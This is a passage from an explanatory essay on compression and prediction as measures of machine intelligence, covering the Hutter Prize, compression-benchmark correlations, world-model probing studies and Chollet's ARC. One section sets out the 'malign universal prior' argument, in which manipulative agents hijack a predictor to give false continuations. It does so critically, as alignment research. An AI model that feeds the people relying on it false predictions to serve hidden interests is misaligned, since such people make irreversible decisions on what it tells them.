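or 800 terabytes of text, before it has saved as much as it cost. Enwik9 is 800,000 times smaller. On that file, a saving of 0.01 bits per byte comes to only 1.25 megabytes, so a model must achieve it with less than 1.25 megabytes of extra code and weights. Even a model that predicted the whole file perfectly couldn't beat the prize's record if its weights took up more than 111 megabytes.

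Delétang and colleagues found that counting Llama 2's 14 gigabytes of parameters worsens its compression rate from 8.9% to 1,408.9%. For Chinchilla, a model ten times as large, the rate goes from 8.3% to 14,008.3%. They also trained a Transformer with 3.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Its rate was 17.0% without its parameters and 17.7% with them, so it compresses better than both large models when parameters are included.

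With enough text, the large models would save more space than they take up. Gzip compresses enwik9 to about 32.3% of its size, so Llama 2 saves 234 megabytes more than gzip per gigabyte and would overtake it after about 60 gigabytes of similar text. Companies run their models on far more text than that, so a score based on one gigabyte greatly exaggerates how much the model's size matters for them.

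Delétang and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, which was trained mostly on text, on images and speech. It compressed image patches to less than half their original size, compared with 58.5% for the specialised format PNG, and recorded speech to less than a quarter, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. Chinchilla's figures again leave out the model's own size. Because nobody retrained it for images or sound, the results show that a network trained on text can adapt to patterns in other kinds of data within a single input.

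The size rule allows some large networks. The weights of tufazip add almost nothing to the compressed size because the decoder recreates them through training, a method Hutter's FAQ recommends. Any knowledge a competitor brings from outside the file, however, counts toward the total size. The prize therefore mainly tests learning algorithms, by measuring how much a system that starts as a small program learns from one gigabyte. Llama 2 and Chinchilla are instead the products of learning from much more data.

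Branwen also argues that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years, except that researchers use its files for comparison. This seems a fair criticism of a contest meant to encourage progress towards general intelligence, but it doesn't count against the measure itself, since a test can be accurate without helping anyone build better systems.

### Scoring predictions of future text

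A contest that doesn't count model size in the score needs another way to stop entrants from memorising the answers. The usual method is to keep a test set separate from the training data. The Hutter Prize FAQ explains why this is unreliable for models trained on much of the internet. The test text may appear in the training data, perhaps as a copy on another site, and even a secret test set may leak. A model that had stored the text would get an excellent score without having learned anything general.

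Branwen proposes to test systems on text that doesn't exist yet. Entrants would submit a finished model, and the organisers would later run it on changes made to Wikipedia after submission. Every model would have the same computing budget for its predictions, but no limit on its size or training. To do well, a model would have to predict which articles will grow and which facts will go out of date.

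Branwen also wants to give every entrant the current champion's predictions and score only improvements on them. Suppose the champion gives probability 1/4 to a word that then appears. An entrant that gave it 1/2 would gain one bit, while one that gave it 1/8 would lose one. The total over all the text is the champion's regret against the entrant, measured in bits. He thinks this would reward new ideas more than size, because a larger model that makes the same predictions as the champion would score nothing.

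The proposal would deal with memorisation and make large models eligible. But it would measure progress relative to the previous winner, so a gain of a million bits might not represent the same improvement from one year to another. To compare systems over time, the organisers would have to keep the old models and run them all on the same new text. It would also still be unclear what the bits represent, since many changes to Wikipedia are routine updates to dates, scores and links.

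Some researchers already use recent text on a small scale. *Nacrith* describes a compressor that combines a language model of 135 million parameters with simpler predictors that learn as they go. It achieves 0.939 bits per byte on the first 100 million bytes of enwik9, and 0.723 on a document published after the language model's training data ended. The second result shows that the compressor doesn't rely on having memorised its input. It doesn't show that the compressor does better on new text, because it comes from a single document, which may be easier to predict than Wikipedia.

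### Do better compressors do better on other tests?

Small gains in compression can visibly improve the text a model writes. *Parameter Golf*, a participant's account of a 2026 contest, compares two models trained for ten minutes on the same data and hardware. One needed 1.22 bits per byte on new text and the other needed 1.06. Given the same passage about a cancelled insurance policy, the first soon produced invented words and a long string of repeated letters, while the second continued with a mostly sensible sentence about the creditors of an estate. One sample proves little, and both models are far weaker than commercial ones, but the comparison illustrates how better prediction can improve grammar.

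Yuzhen Huang and co-authors tested the claim more systematically in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured 31 publicly available language models on general knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area, they calculated each model's bits per character on recent text of that kind and compared this with the model's average benchmark score in that area. They used twelve benchmarks across the three areas.

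Bits per character is a fairer measure than loss per token for comparing models, because models divide text into different tokens. A model that needs 2.4 bits for a token of four characters uses 0.6 bits per character. Another that needs 3 bits for a token of six characters uses 0.5 bits per character, so it compresses better even though its loss per token is higher.

In each area, the points lay close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95. The correlation is negative because fewer bits mean better compression. A straight line with that correlation accounts for about 90% of the variation in the models' average scores. The relationship held even though the models came from many organisations and had different designs and training data. This is good evidence that, among the models of that time, how well a model compressed programming text was enough to estimate how well it would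 do on programming tests.

The relation may not be linear in general. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) examined code models using a wider range of programming languages and tasks and a new collection of code from GitHub. Because the models formatted their answers differently, each first received a little extra training to make the comparison fair. The results fitted a logarithmic curve, and the paper suggests that the earlier straight line was a section of this curve.

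A straight line and a logarithmic curve are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. Suppose scores rise in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of bits per character. Going from 0.6 to 0.5 bits then adds 0.18 units to the score, and going from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 0.22, a difference small enough to miss in noisy data. But going from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 0.41. On such a curve, each further saving of 0.1 bits would raise scores by more than the last, and a straight line fitted to weaker models would underestimate the scores of stronger ones. The curve can't continue indefinitely, because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%.

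### What the correlation leaves out

A close correlation doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores. Larger models with more training data usually do better on both measures, so a comparison of small and large models would show a correlation even if neither result affected the other. A stronger test would compare models of the same size with the same amount of training. If those with fewer bits per character still had higher scores, differences in scale couldn't explain the correlation.

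Training data can also distort both compression and benchmark scores. A model that has seen the test text will compress it too well, which is why Huang and co-authors used recent text. Training on questions like those in a benchmark may help a model score well on it without compressing text much better. A model's distance from the line relating the two measures can be a warning sign, but that assumes the line is correct.

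The largest gap in this evidence is that Huang and co-authors studied models trained only to predict text, so their correlation doesn't necessarily apply to the systems most people use. Developers now train most models further, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, and at this stage a model is no longer trained to predict ordinary writing. On a web page, an advertisement or another question may follow a question, and a good predictor gives these continuations a substantial probability. An assistant trained to answer questions gives them almost none, so its log loss on the page is higher, though it is more useful to the person who asked.

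Reasoning models raise a further difficulty. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and often solve more problems when they have time to write more steps. The same model can therefore get different benchmark scores depending on how much time it has, while its bits per character on a fixed text stay the same. Part of its ability comes from how it uses its predictions, much as the agent in Legg and Hutter's playground got more reward by looking two steps ahead without predicting any better.

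*Information Capacity* (2025) includes computation in the measure by comparing how well a model compresses text with how much computation it needs to do so. Models of different sizes from the same series had similar values. The measure is therefore useful for comparing the efficiency of different series and for predicting how a larger model in a series will perform, but it doesn't show which model in a series is the most capable. It also doesn't cover the benefit of letting a model reason for longer, because it counts only the computation needed to predict a given text.

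### SuperARC: asking for the short program

The tests described so far measure how good the probabilities are, regardless of what produces them. SuperARC, published by Hector Zenil and co-authors in *Nature Communications* in 2026, instead tests whether a model can find a short description of the data. Language models must either continue a sequence of numbers or bits or write a program or formula that produces it.

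To score high on the test, a program must compress the data as well as reproduce them. For the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, a program that prints these five numbers reproduces the data without compressing them. One that prints the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 5 gets more credit. It uses a rule, which also predicts that the next number is 36. The test's designers can generate new sequences whenever they like, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the answers in advance.

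Zenil and co-authors conclude that language models rely heavily on memorised patterns and have made only small, unsteady progress on these tasks, with some newer versions doing worse than older ones. They compare the models with their own method, which uses the outputs of very large numbers of small Turing machines and treats a sequence as simple if many of them print it. On short binary sequences, this method did better than the language models.

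That comparison favours their method, because the method searches for the same kind of description that the test scores highly. The comparison also used short sequences, where the choice of machine matters most. A sequence of twelve bits may have a short program on a small Turing machine and a longer one in Python, and the invariance theorem allows this difference to be much larger than twelve bits. A language model that answers with a short Python program may therefore have found a simple rule, even if that rule needs a long program on the reference machines.

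Some sequences also have more than one reasonable continuation. Most people would continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, by doubling, but 31 also fits. Joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the inside into at most 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31 regions for one to six points. Asking for a program reduces this problem because the program shows which rule the model used.

A model may get worse at finding rules in short sequences while its developers improve it at writing software or answering medical questions. The reported declines in rule-finding matter to users who need that skill, but they would show a decline in general intelligence only if success on these sequences predicted success on other tasks. Showing that it does would require the same kind of evidence that Huang and co-authors collected for bits per character.

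## Whether accurate prediction requires a model of the world

A short program that prints a sequence of numbers encodes a rule for the numbers but need not describe what produced them. A program that predicts everything an observer sees might likewise need only the patterns in the observations, or it might have to represent the world behind them.

A world model here means an internal representation from which a system can work out what would happen in its surroundings, including what would happen if it took actions it has not yet tried. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous because researchers also use it for video generators and other kinds of predictor.

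### What the shortest program would contain

Suppose the data are the readings of one camera. A program that contains the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe computes what happens everywhere. To print only the camera's readings, the program also needs an address for the camera's place and time, and a rule for turning the physical state there into bits. If there are 2^300 possible addresses (about 10^90), a typical one takes about 300 bits.

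If the laws give only probabilities, the predictor also incurs log loss on every random event that affects the camera. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, so the laws are deterministic. But the address must then specify the camera's branch, which takes about as many bits as the log loss would have been.

The program includes the laws and the address only once, so they shorten the total code if there are enough data. Suppose the laws, the starting state and the readout rule take 2,000 bits, and the address takes 300. A rival program has only rules about the readings, such as that bright periods alternate with dark ones. It is 300 bits long but needs 0.01 more bits to encode each reading. The rival gives the shorter total code until there are 200,000 readings, and the program with the laws does after that.

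The universal prior gives weight to both programs, so Solomonoff's predictor would shift from one to the other as data accumulate. A predictor with limited computing time can't simulate a universe to predict one camera's output. It has to use something closer to the rival program, perhaps with added models of nearby objects.

### Programs that contain manipulators

The length of the address is central to an argument by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops. Some short programs compute universes in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that observers elsewhere make decisions using the universal prior. They might also work out which places in their own universe have short addresses. Programs that print what happens at those places have relatively high weights. By controlling what happens there, the beings could make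 such a program print exactly what our camera has recorded so far, followed by a false continuation that would lead us to act in their interest.

Such a program must match all the data so far, as an honest simulation of our universe does, but it might be shorter. Suppose the laws of the two universes take equally many bits to specify, and the honest program needs another 300 bits to locate our camera. The beings would target only observers who base important decisions on the universal prior. If there are 2^150 such targets and the beings divide their efforts equally among them, specifying ours takes 150 bits, and a short output address might take another 50. The manipulative program then starts with 2^100 times the honest program's weight, and it keeps this advantage for as long as both predict the data equally well.

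One reply is that the beings have too little computing power, since a predictor that uses the universal prior in effect runs every program, including the one that contains them. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a LessWrong discussion, a sceptic says that the argument depends on a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and that needed to understand it well enough to control it. Another participant answers that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency. This answer is fair for general reasoning about the prior, since people prove theorems about it without computing it. But the beings would also have to reproduce our camera's readings exactly, which is much harder.

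We could instead give slow programs less weight. This would lower the weight of the program containing the manipulative beings, which has to compute their whole universe, including their calculations about ours. But it would also lower the weight of the program that simulates our universe. Most of the weight might then go to programs that only describe patterns in the readings.

If the honest program is 2,300 bits long, the regret bound limits the universal predictor's extra log loss to 2,300 bits, however many manipulative programs there are. But a single false prediction could do harm if someone relies on it for an irreversible decision.

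The argument shows that a program could predict a camera perfectly for years while modelling the wrong universe. It doesn't establish that manipulators would dominate the prior, because nobody knows the real code lengths, and they depend on the choice of universal machine.

### Prediction and causation

A correct description of the data can leave out what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal chance and agree 90% of the time. If X causes Y, a program can draw X by tossing a fair coin and then copy it to Y with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, the program does the same with X and Y swapped. A hidden common cause could produce the same pattern.

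| Hypothesis | Bits per observed pair | Probability that Y = 1 if someone sets X to 1 | Probability that X = 1 if someone sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.469 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 1.469 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden common cause | 1.469 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three hypotheses compress 1,000 observed pairs from 2,000 bits to about 1,469, and a billion more observed pairs would not distinguish them. A preference for short programs doesn't favor either of the first two, because they are mirror images of each other. But if someone sets X to 1 regardless of Y, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second.

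The natural reply is that a predictor should also receive data from interventions. Suppose X causes Y, and an experimenter sets X in 20 trials. The correct hypothesis has an average log loss of 0.469 bits on each resulting value of Y, and the other two have a loss of 1 bit. After 20 trials the expected difference is 10.6 bits, enough to multiply the correct hypothesis's weight relative to each of the others by about 1,600. If X doesn't cause Y, the experimenter must also set Y to distinguish the remaining two hypotheses.

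This reply is correct even for a predictor that never acts. Text contains many reports of experiments, and a system that predicts their results well has to capture some causal relations. But to reveal whether X causes Y, a record must show that someone set X independently of Y's other causes. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, a record of who took it and who died can make a helpful drug look harmful. An agent such as AIXI can intervene itself, although it learns only about the interventions it tries.

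### Board positions inside a network

Researchers have looked for world models in networks by training them on small worlds whose rules are fully known. One is Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a Transformer on lists of moves. The Transformer learned to continue games with legal moves, although its input never included the board or the rules.

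The researchers then trained probes, which are small programs that read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. A probe could identify with high accuracy which squares were black, white or empty, but only if it combined the network's signals in non-linear ways. In some situations, the researchers could change the network's moves accordingly by altering its internal representation of the board. This is better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because a probe may find information that the network doesn't use.

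*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler code, in which the network represents each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent. A weighted sum of the network's signals can recover whose disc it is but not its colour, because the current player is black on one turn and white on the next. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the tests to seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples.

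A network may represent the board and still not use that representation when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving every Othello position a random label, 0 or 1. They trained networks further on a small sample of labelled games, then looked at the labels the networks gave other games. A network that relies on the board should give two games the same label if they reach the same position, and often different labels if they don't.

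A Transformer that had first learned to predict moves scored 0.703 out of 1 for treating identical positions alike, and an untrained one scored 0.708. For telling different positions apart, they scored 0.624 and 0.843 respectively. In four other types of network, learning to predict moves raised the score for treating identical positions alike but lowered the score for telling different ones apart. The trained networks tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often drew an incorrect board that allowed exactly the same moves as the correct one.

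We might expect this from training on the next move alone. Two positions with the same legal moves require the same immediate prediction, even if they lead to different games later. The network has to keep the information that distinguishes them to predict later moves well, but it need not give that information much weight in a new task.

### A map of Manhattan

A predictor can also be highly accurate on the next step without having any model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a predictor that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its log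 loss is also nearly the best possible, because it does worse than the ideal predictor only in the last few hundred of the 7,000 moves.

They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes through a city end at the same intersection, the same onward routes should be possible from both, and if they end at different intersections, some onward route should be possible from only one. The researchers trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions between places where real New York taxi rides began and ended, on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks almost always chose a legal next turn and usually found the shortest route. But they often failed the longer tests, and the maps reconstructed from their routes contained impossible streets and flyovers. Detours that forced the networks off course also led them to produce invalid routes.

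From this, Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined one of these networks, trained on random walks through Manhattan, and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the network's internal activity whether the taxi was there. They also inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

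The network also used this map. The researchers changed the network's internal record of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move then led from there to the destination in at least one test ride. A separate signal represented the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

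The network made these errors mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their representations overlap. In the test used to reconstruct the map, journeys were much longer than in training, with a median distance from start to destination of 32 moves instead of 9. The position signal could then become too weak to stand out from the others, and the network chose a turn that was legal at another intersection. This happened on 8.5% of rides. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of the illegal moves.

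Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network represented the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test of continuations. The earlier behavioural test therefore did not show that the network lacked a map. The test is still useful for judging the network's directions, because a network with a good map can include streets that don't exist in its routes.

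### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

The same question arises in physics. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and his laws predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a force that depends on mass and distance, and his laws also apply to objects that Kepler's do not describe.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits given numbers, to its outputs. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. Four other samples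 gave four other formulas, none of them Newton's. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and before training the symbols for neighbouring positions were no more alike than any others. The network had learned only roughly where the positions lie, which makes distances and forces hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols with ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not grow out of control when the network predicted many steps ahead.

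With these changes, the networks learned Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's force law. Networks given the last 100 positions represented the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but represented the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws over a short interval, but too few to fit an ellipse reliably.

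The networks with the longer context also predicted better, because fitting one curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Choosing the network with the lowest error in this experiment would therefore have given a poorer representation of the force. To get a network that represented Newton's force, Liu and colleagues had to restrict it using a fact they already knew about his laws. Their probes show that the force can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it to make predictions.

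*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) found a more basic gap in artificial worlds where some transitions are the inverses of others, so that knowing one determines the other. Transformers trained to predict the next state learned every transition they had seen, but were correct on at most 0.4% of the inverse transitions left out of training, which is no better than chance. Making the networks up to 17 times larger, enlarging the world or training for longer did not help. The same network got 97% right when trained on how transitions combine.

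A program that stated the inverse rule would be shorter because it could list far fewer transitions. The networks trained only on next states could predict all their training data without learning the rule. Low log loss on past data therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has found the shortest description of the data, and a longer description may give different predictions for new cases.

### Why agents with many goals need a model

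These experiments concern what networks happen to learn, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain agents must have learned a model of their environment, whatever their design. The theorem covers agents that can be given goals, including long sequences of subgoals and choices between such sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might be told to clean the kitchen and then the living room, or the reverse, before returning to its charger.

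The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. The agent must choose its actions deterministically, and on every goal with at most n subgoals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, for example, it must succeed at least half as often as an ideal agent.

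The proof extracts the model by giving the agent goals and watching its choices. Suppose we want to know the probability P that pressing a button opens a door. We let the agent choose between two bets on 100 presses, one that the door will open at most r times and one that it will open more than r times. If P is 0.7, an ideal agent takes the second bet when r is 50 and the first when r is 90. It switches at about 70, which gives P to within about one hundredth. A less competent agent may switch at the wrong point, but it can't be far wrong without failing too often.

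In general, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the allowed error is 0.1 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.01 for goals with 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it meets the standard on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.001, the same δ and 101 subgoals, the allowed error is about 0.006, six times the probability.

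Doing reasonably well on every goal is a demanding requirement, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that failed completely on some goals, in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model was still roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of subgoals, as in the theorem.

The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals concern only the next state. Suppose such an agent presses whichever of two buttons is more likely to open a door. Its choice shows which probability is higher, but the two could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not contain any information that limits the probabilities' values. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single fixed reward, such as AIQI, because the method for extracting the model depends on giving the agent many different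 goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment's state, act partly at random, or can achieve fewer kinds of goal. This matters because almost no real agent sees everything, and language models usually choose their words with some randomness.

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves that an agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without calculating anything. One could still use the method in the proof to recover the environment's probabilities from the table, because whoever filled it in needed that information.

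The recovered model covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but not every causal relation. Suppose X and Y from the earlier example are both part of the environment's next state. To achieve any of its goals, the agent needs to know only that they agree 90% of the time, not which one causes the other. But if someone forces X to be 1, the agent can't tell whether Y will still tend to match it. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of such changes must have learned a causal model. Adapting to a changed environment therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

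### Kepler and the stenographer

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) examines how compression relates to understanding, starting from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions. Kepler condensed these records into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened them by inventing abbreviations for common terms, but only Kepler's compression helped anyone understand the planets.

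The stenographer found a real pattern in Brahe's notation. The abbreviations would shorten another catalogue in the same notation, even one with invented positions, but they would not help anyone predict where Venus will be next month. Kepler's laws describe a pattern in the planets' motion, so they apply to observations that nobody has made yet. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a compression score alone cannot show what has been understood. We also need to know which structure the compressor has found.

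On their account, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts are related, which makes the domain easier to predict and therefore to compress. They call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. Compression can be a misleading sign of understanding even when it finds deep structure. For example, the single connective "not both" can replace all the usual connectives of logic, such as "and", "or" and "not". This shortens the list of basic terms and reveals something about logic, but it makes ordinary reasoning harder to follow, since "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)".

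Queloz and Beckmann also explain why people prize short explanations. We need to decide whom to trust and learn from, often without seeing much of their work, and someone who can state a few general principles is easier to judge and learn from. Training a network only to predict doesn't reward it for being easy to judge or learn from. They therefore expect such networks to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to explain.

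Their account convincingly separates Kepler from the stenographer, but a test of prediction could have done so too, since only Kepler's laws reduce the log loss on future positions of Venus. Kepler and Newton are harder to separate. Kepler's ellipses can predict the orbits of planets around one sun as well as Newton's laws can, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment the networks that fitted ellipses predicted better. Newton's laws have the advantage when the data also include moons, comets, tides and falling objects, because one set of laws then replaces many separate descriptions.

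## One score or several: learning efficiency and profiles of ability

Kepler's and Newton's laws predict the planets about equally well, so the choice between them depends on what else one wants to predict. Intelligence scores likewise depend on the choice of tasks. Suppose agent P earns 0.9 in simple environments and 0.1 in complex ones, while agent Q earns 0.5 in both. If simple environments are weighted 3/4 and complex ones 1/4, P leads 0.7 to 0.5. If we swap the weights, Q leads 0.5 to 0.3. With equal weights they tie, even though they suit different work.

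We already know all the agents' results, so more testing can't settle which is more intelligent. Someone has to choose how much weight to give each result. In the Legg–Hutter score, the weights depend on the length of each environment's program, which depends on the choice of universal machine. An examiner sets the weights by deciding how many questions to ask on each subject.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that no neutral choice exists. Human intelligence is not general enough to cope with every possible task. People can find close to the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, which he calls its scope, and a value for each task, which he admits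 is subjective. For now, he would use tasks that matter to humans.

### Skill that designers can buy

Chollet also objects to measuring skill alone. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we can take the skill as a sign of a wider ability to learn. This inference fails for machines because their designers can build in their own knowledge, as the engineers of Deep Blue did, or provide so much training data that the machine rarely meets anything new. Chollet describes a program that stores situations with good responses to them and, in a new situation, uses the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but more data would not help it outside that game.

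His main example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

The objection applies to the Legg–Hutter score too. The finite table of AIXI's actions would score within 0.01 of AIXI without learning anything.

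### Efficiency instead of skill

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains relative to its built-in knowledge and experience. He attributes intelligence to the learner and skill to the program it produces. For example, the learner might be an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, and the program a network that plays one of them. After training, the network faces new situations on its own.

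The formal version uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can read y at no cost, so it is small if y contains most of what is needed to produce x. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough in the final evaluation, R the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and L the learner before training. Then

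priors = (K(S) − K(S|L)) / K(S),

experience = Σ (K(S|Lₜ) − K(S|Lₜ, dₜ)) / K(S),

generalisation difficulty = K(S|R, L) / K(S).

Priors are the share of the solution that the learner already has. Experience adds up, over all training steps, the relevant information in each new piece of data dₜ that the learner at that step, Lₜ, still lacks. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found even with the best training program and the learner in hand. (Chollet's wording calls it the share these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.) Each task then contributes

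value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the learner's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope. For each task, the formula also averages over the different courses of training the learner might receive.

Suppose S is 1,000 bits long, and two learners start with 200 of those bits and end up with S. The first absorbs everything it sees, so it needs 800 relevant bits. As fractions of S's length, its priors are 0.2 and its experience is 0.8. The second has to see each piece of information twice to retain it, and the repeats still count as new information, so its experience is 1.6. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both, the first learner's ratio is 0.5/1.0 = 0.5 and the second's is 0.5/1.8 = 0.28.

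The first learner's total of 1 is about the lowest possible for a deterministic learner that ends up with S, since all the information in S must have come from its starting state or its training. Once a learner's total is about as low as possible, only a higher generalisation difficulty can raise its ratio. A system that starts with the complete solution has a difficulty of zero, so it gets no credit for the task however well it performs. This is awkward if "intelligent" is meant to cover a chess grandmaster's play, but Chollet intends it. He accepts skill as the right measure when one only wants a machine to do the task.

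### Is the shortest program the best learner?

Chollet's definition conflicts with the advice to choose the shortest description of the data. If the shortest program that fits the training situations also does well in the evaluation, he counts the task as having no generalisation difficulty. A learner that always chose that program would therefore get no credit for any task it succeeded at.

Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. In the training data, −0.75 is labeled false and 0.15 is labeled true, and the short rule "true if x is above 0" fits. The next point, −0.1, is labeled true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. He concludes that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that looked useless in the past.

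The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but not that it usually does worse. If the label of −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. Solomonoff's predictor partly avoids the problem, because it gives weight to both programs and shifts that weight towards whichever predicts better.

### Measuring what a learner starts with

No program can compute Chollet's formula, because it consists of Kolmogorov complexities. The logician Yuri Gurevich adds in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that no computable function approximates Kolmogorov complexity to within any fixed error. Upper bounds don't solve the problem, because upper bounds on a numerator and denominator don't bound the fraction.

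The choice of programming language also matters more here than it does for K alone. In Gurevich's example, the two complexities in the generalisation difficulty are 1 and 100 bits, for a ratio of 1/100. In another language every complexity is a million bits higher, so the ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1, and the same task goes from almost no difficulty to almost the maximum. Gurevich accepts in principle that one could settle on a language with little built-in information, but he regards the formalism as an inspiration for Chollet's approach rather than its foundation.

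Even with a fixed language, someone has to decide when the learner starts. Suppose training has already given a language model 900 of the 1,000 bits in S. If L is the finished model, its priors are 0.9 and the generalisation difficulty is at most 0.1. If L is the untrained network, the same 900 bits count as experience, and the difficulty could be much higher. This choice can change the model's intelligence score severalfold without any change to the model. The same question arises for humans, since an adult brings both an evolved brain and decades of practice to any test.

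Chollet accepts that fully quantifying priors is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and listing the priors that a test assumes. His own list comes from developmental psychology and covers objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. He notes that psychologists have not established exactly which knowledge is innate.

Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, for his view of Chollet's definition. Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Gurevich thinks that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of it. Chollet doesn't claim that it is; he offers the definition as a guide for research and mentions that one could also count computation, time, energy or risk.

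### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to control these quantities without calculating them. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. One rule is to extend a diagonal line so that it bounces off an obstacle. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one helps little with the next. The small number of examples limits experience, and the rules are supposed to need only the priors on Chollet's list.

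His 2019 paper acknowledges that ARC did not measure the generalisation difficulty of its puzzles, that nobody had shown that success on it predicted success at anything else, and that the puzzles might have shortcuts he hadn't foreseen. He also wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the test.

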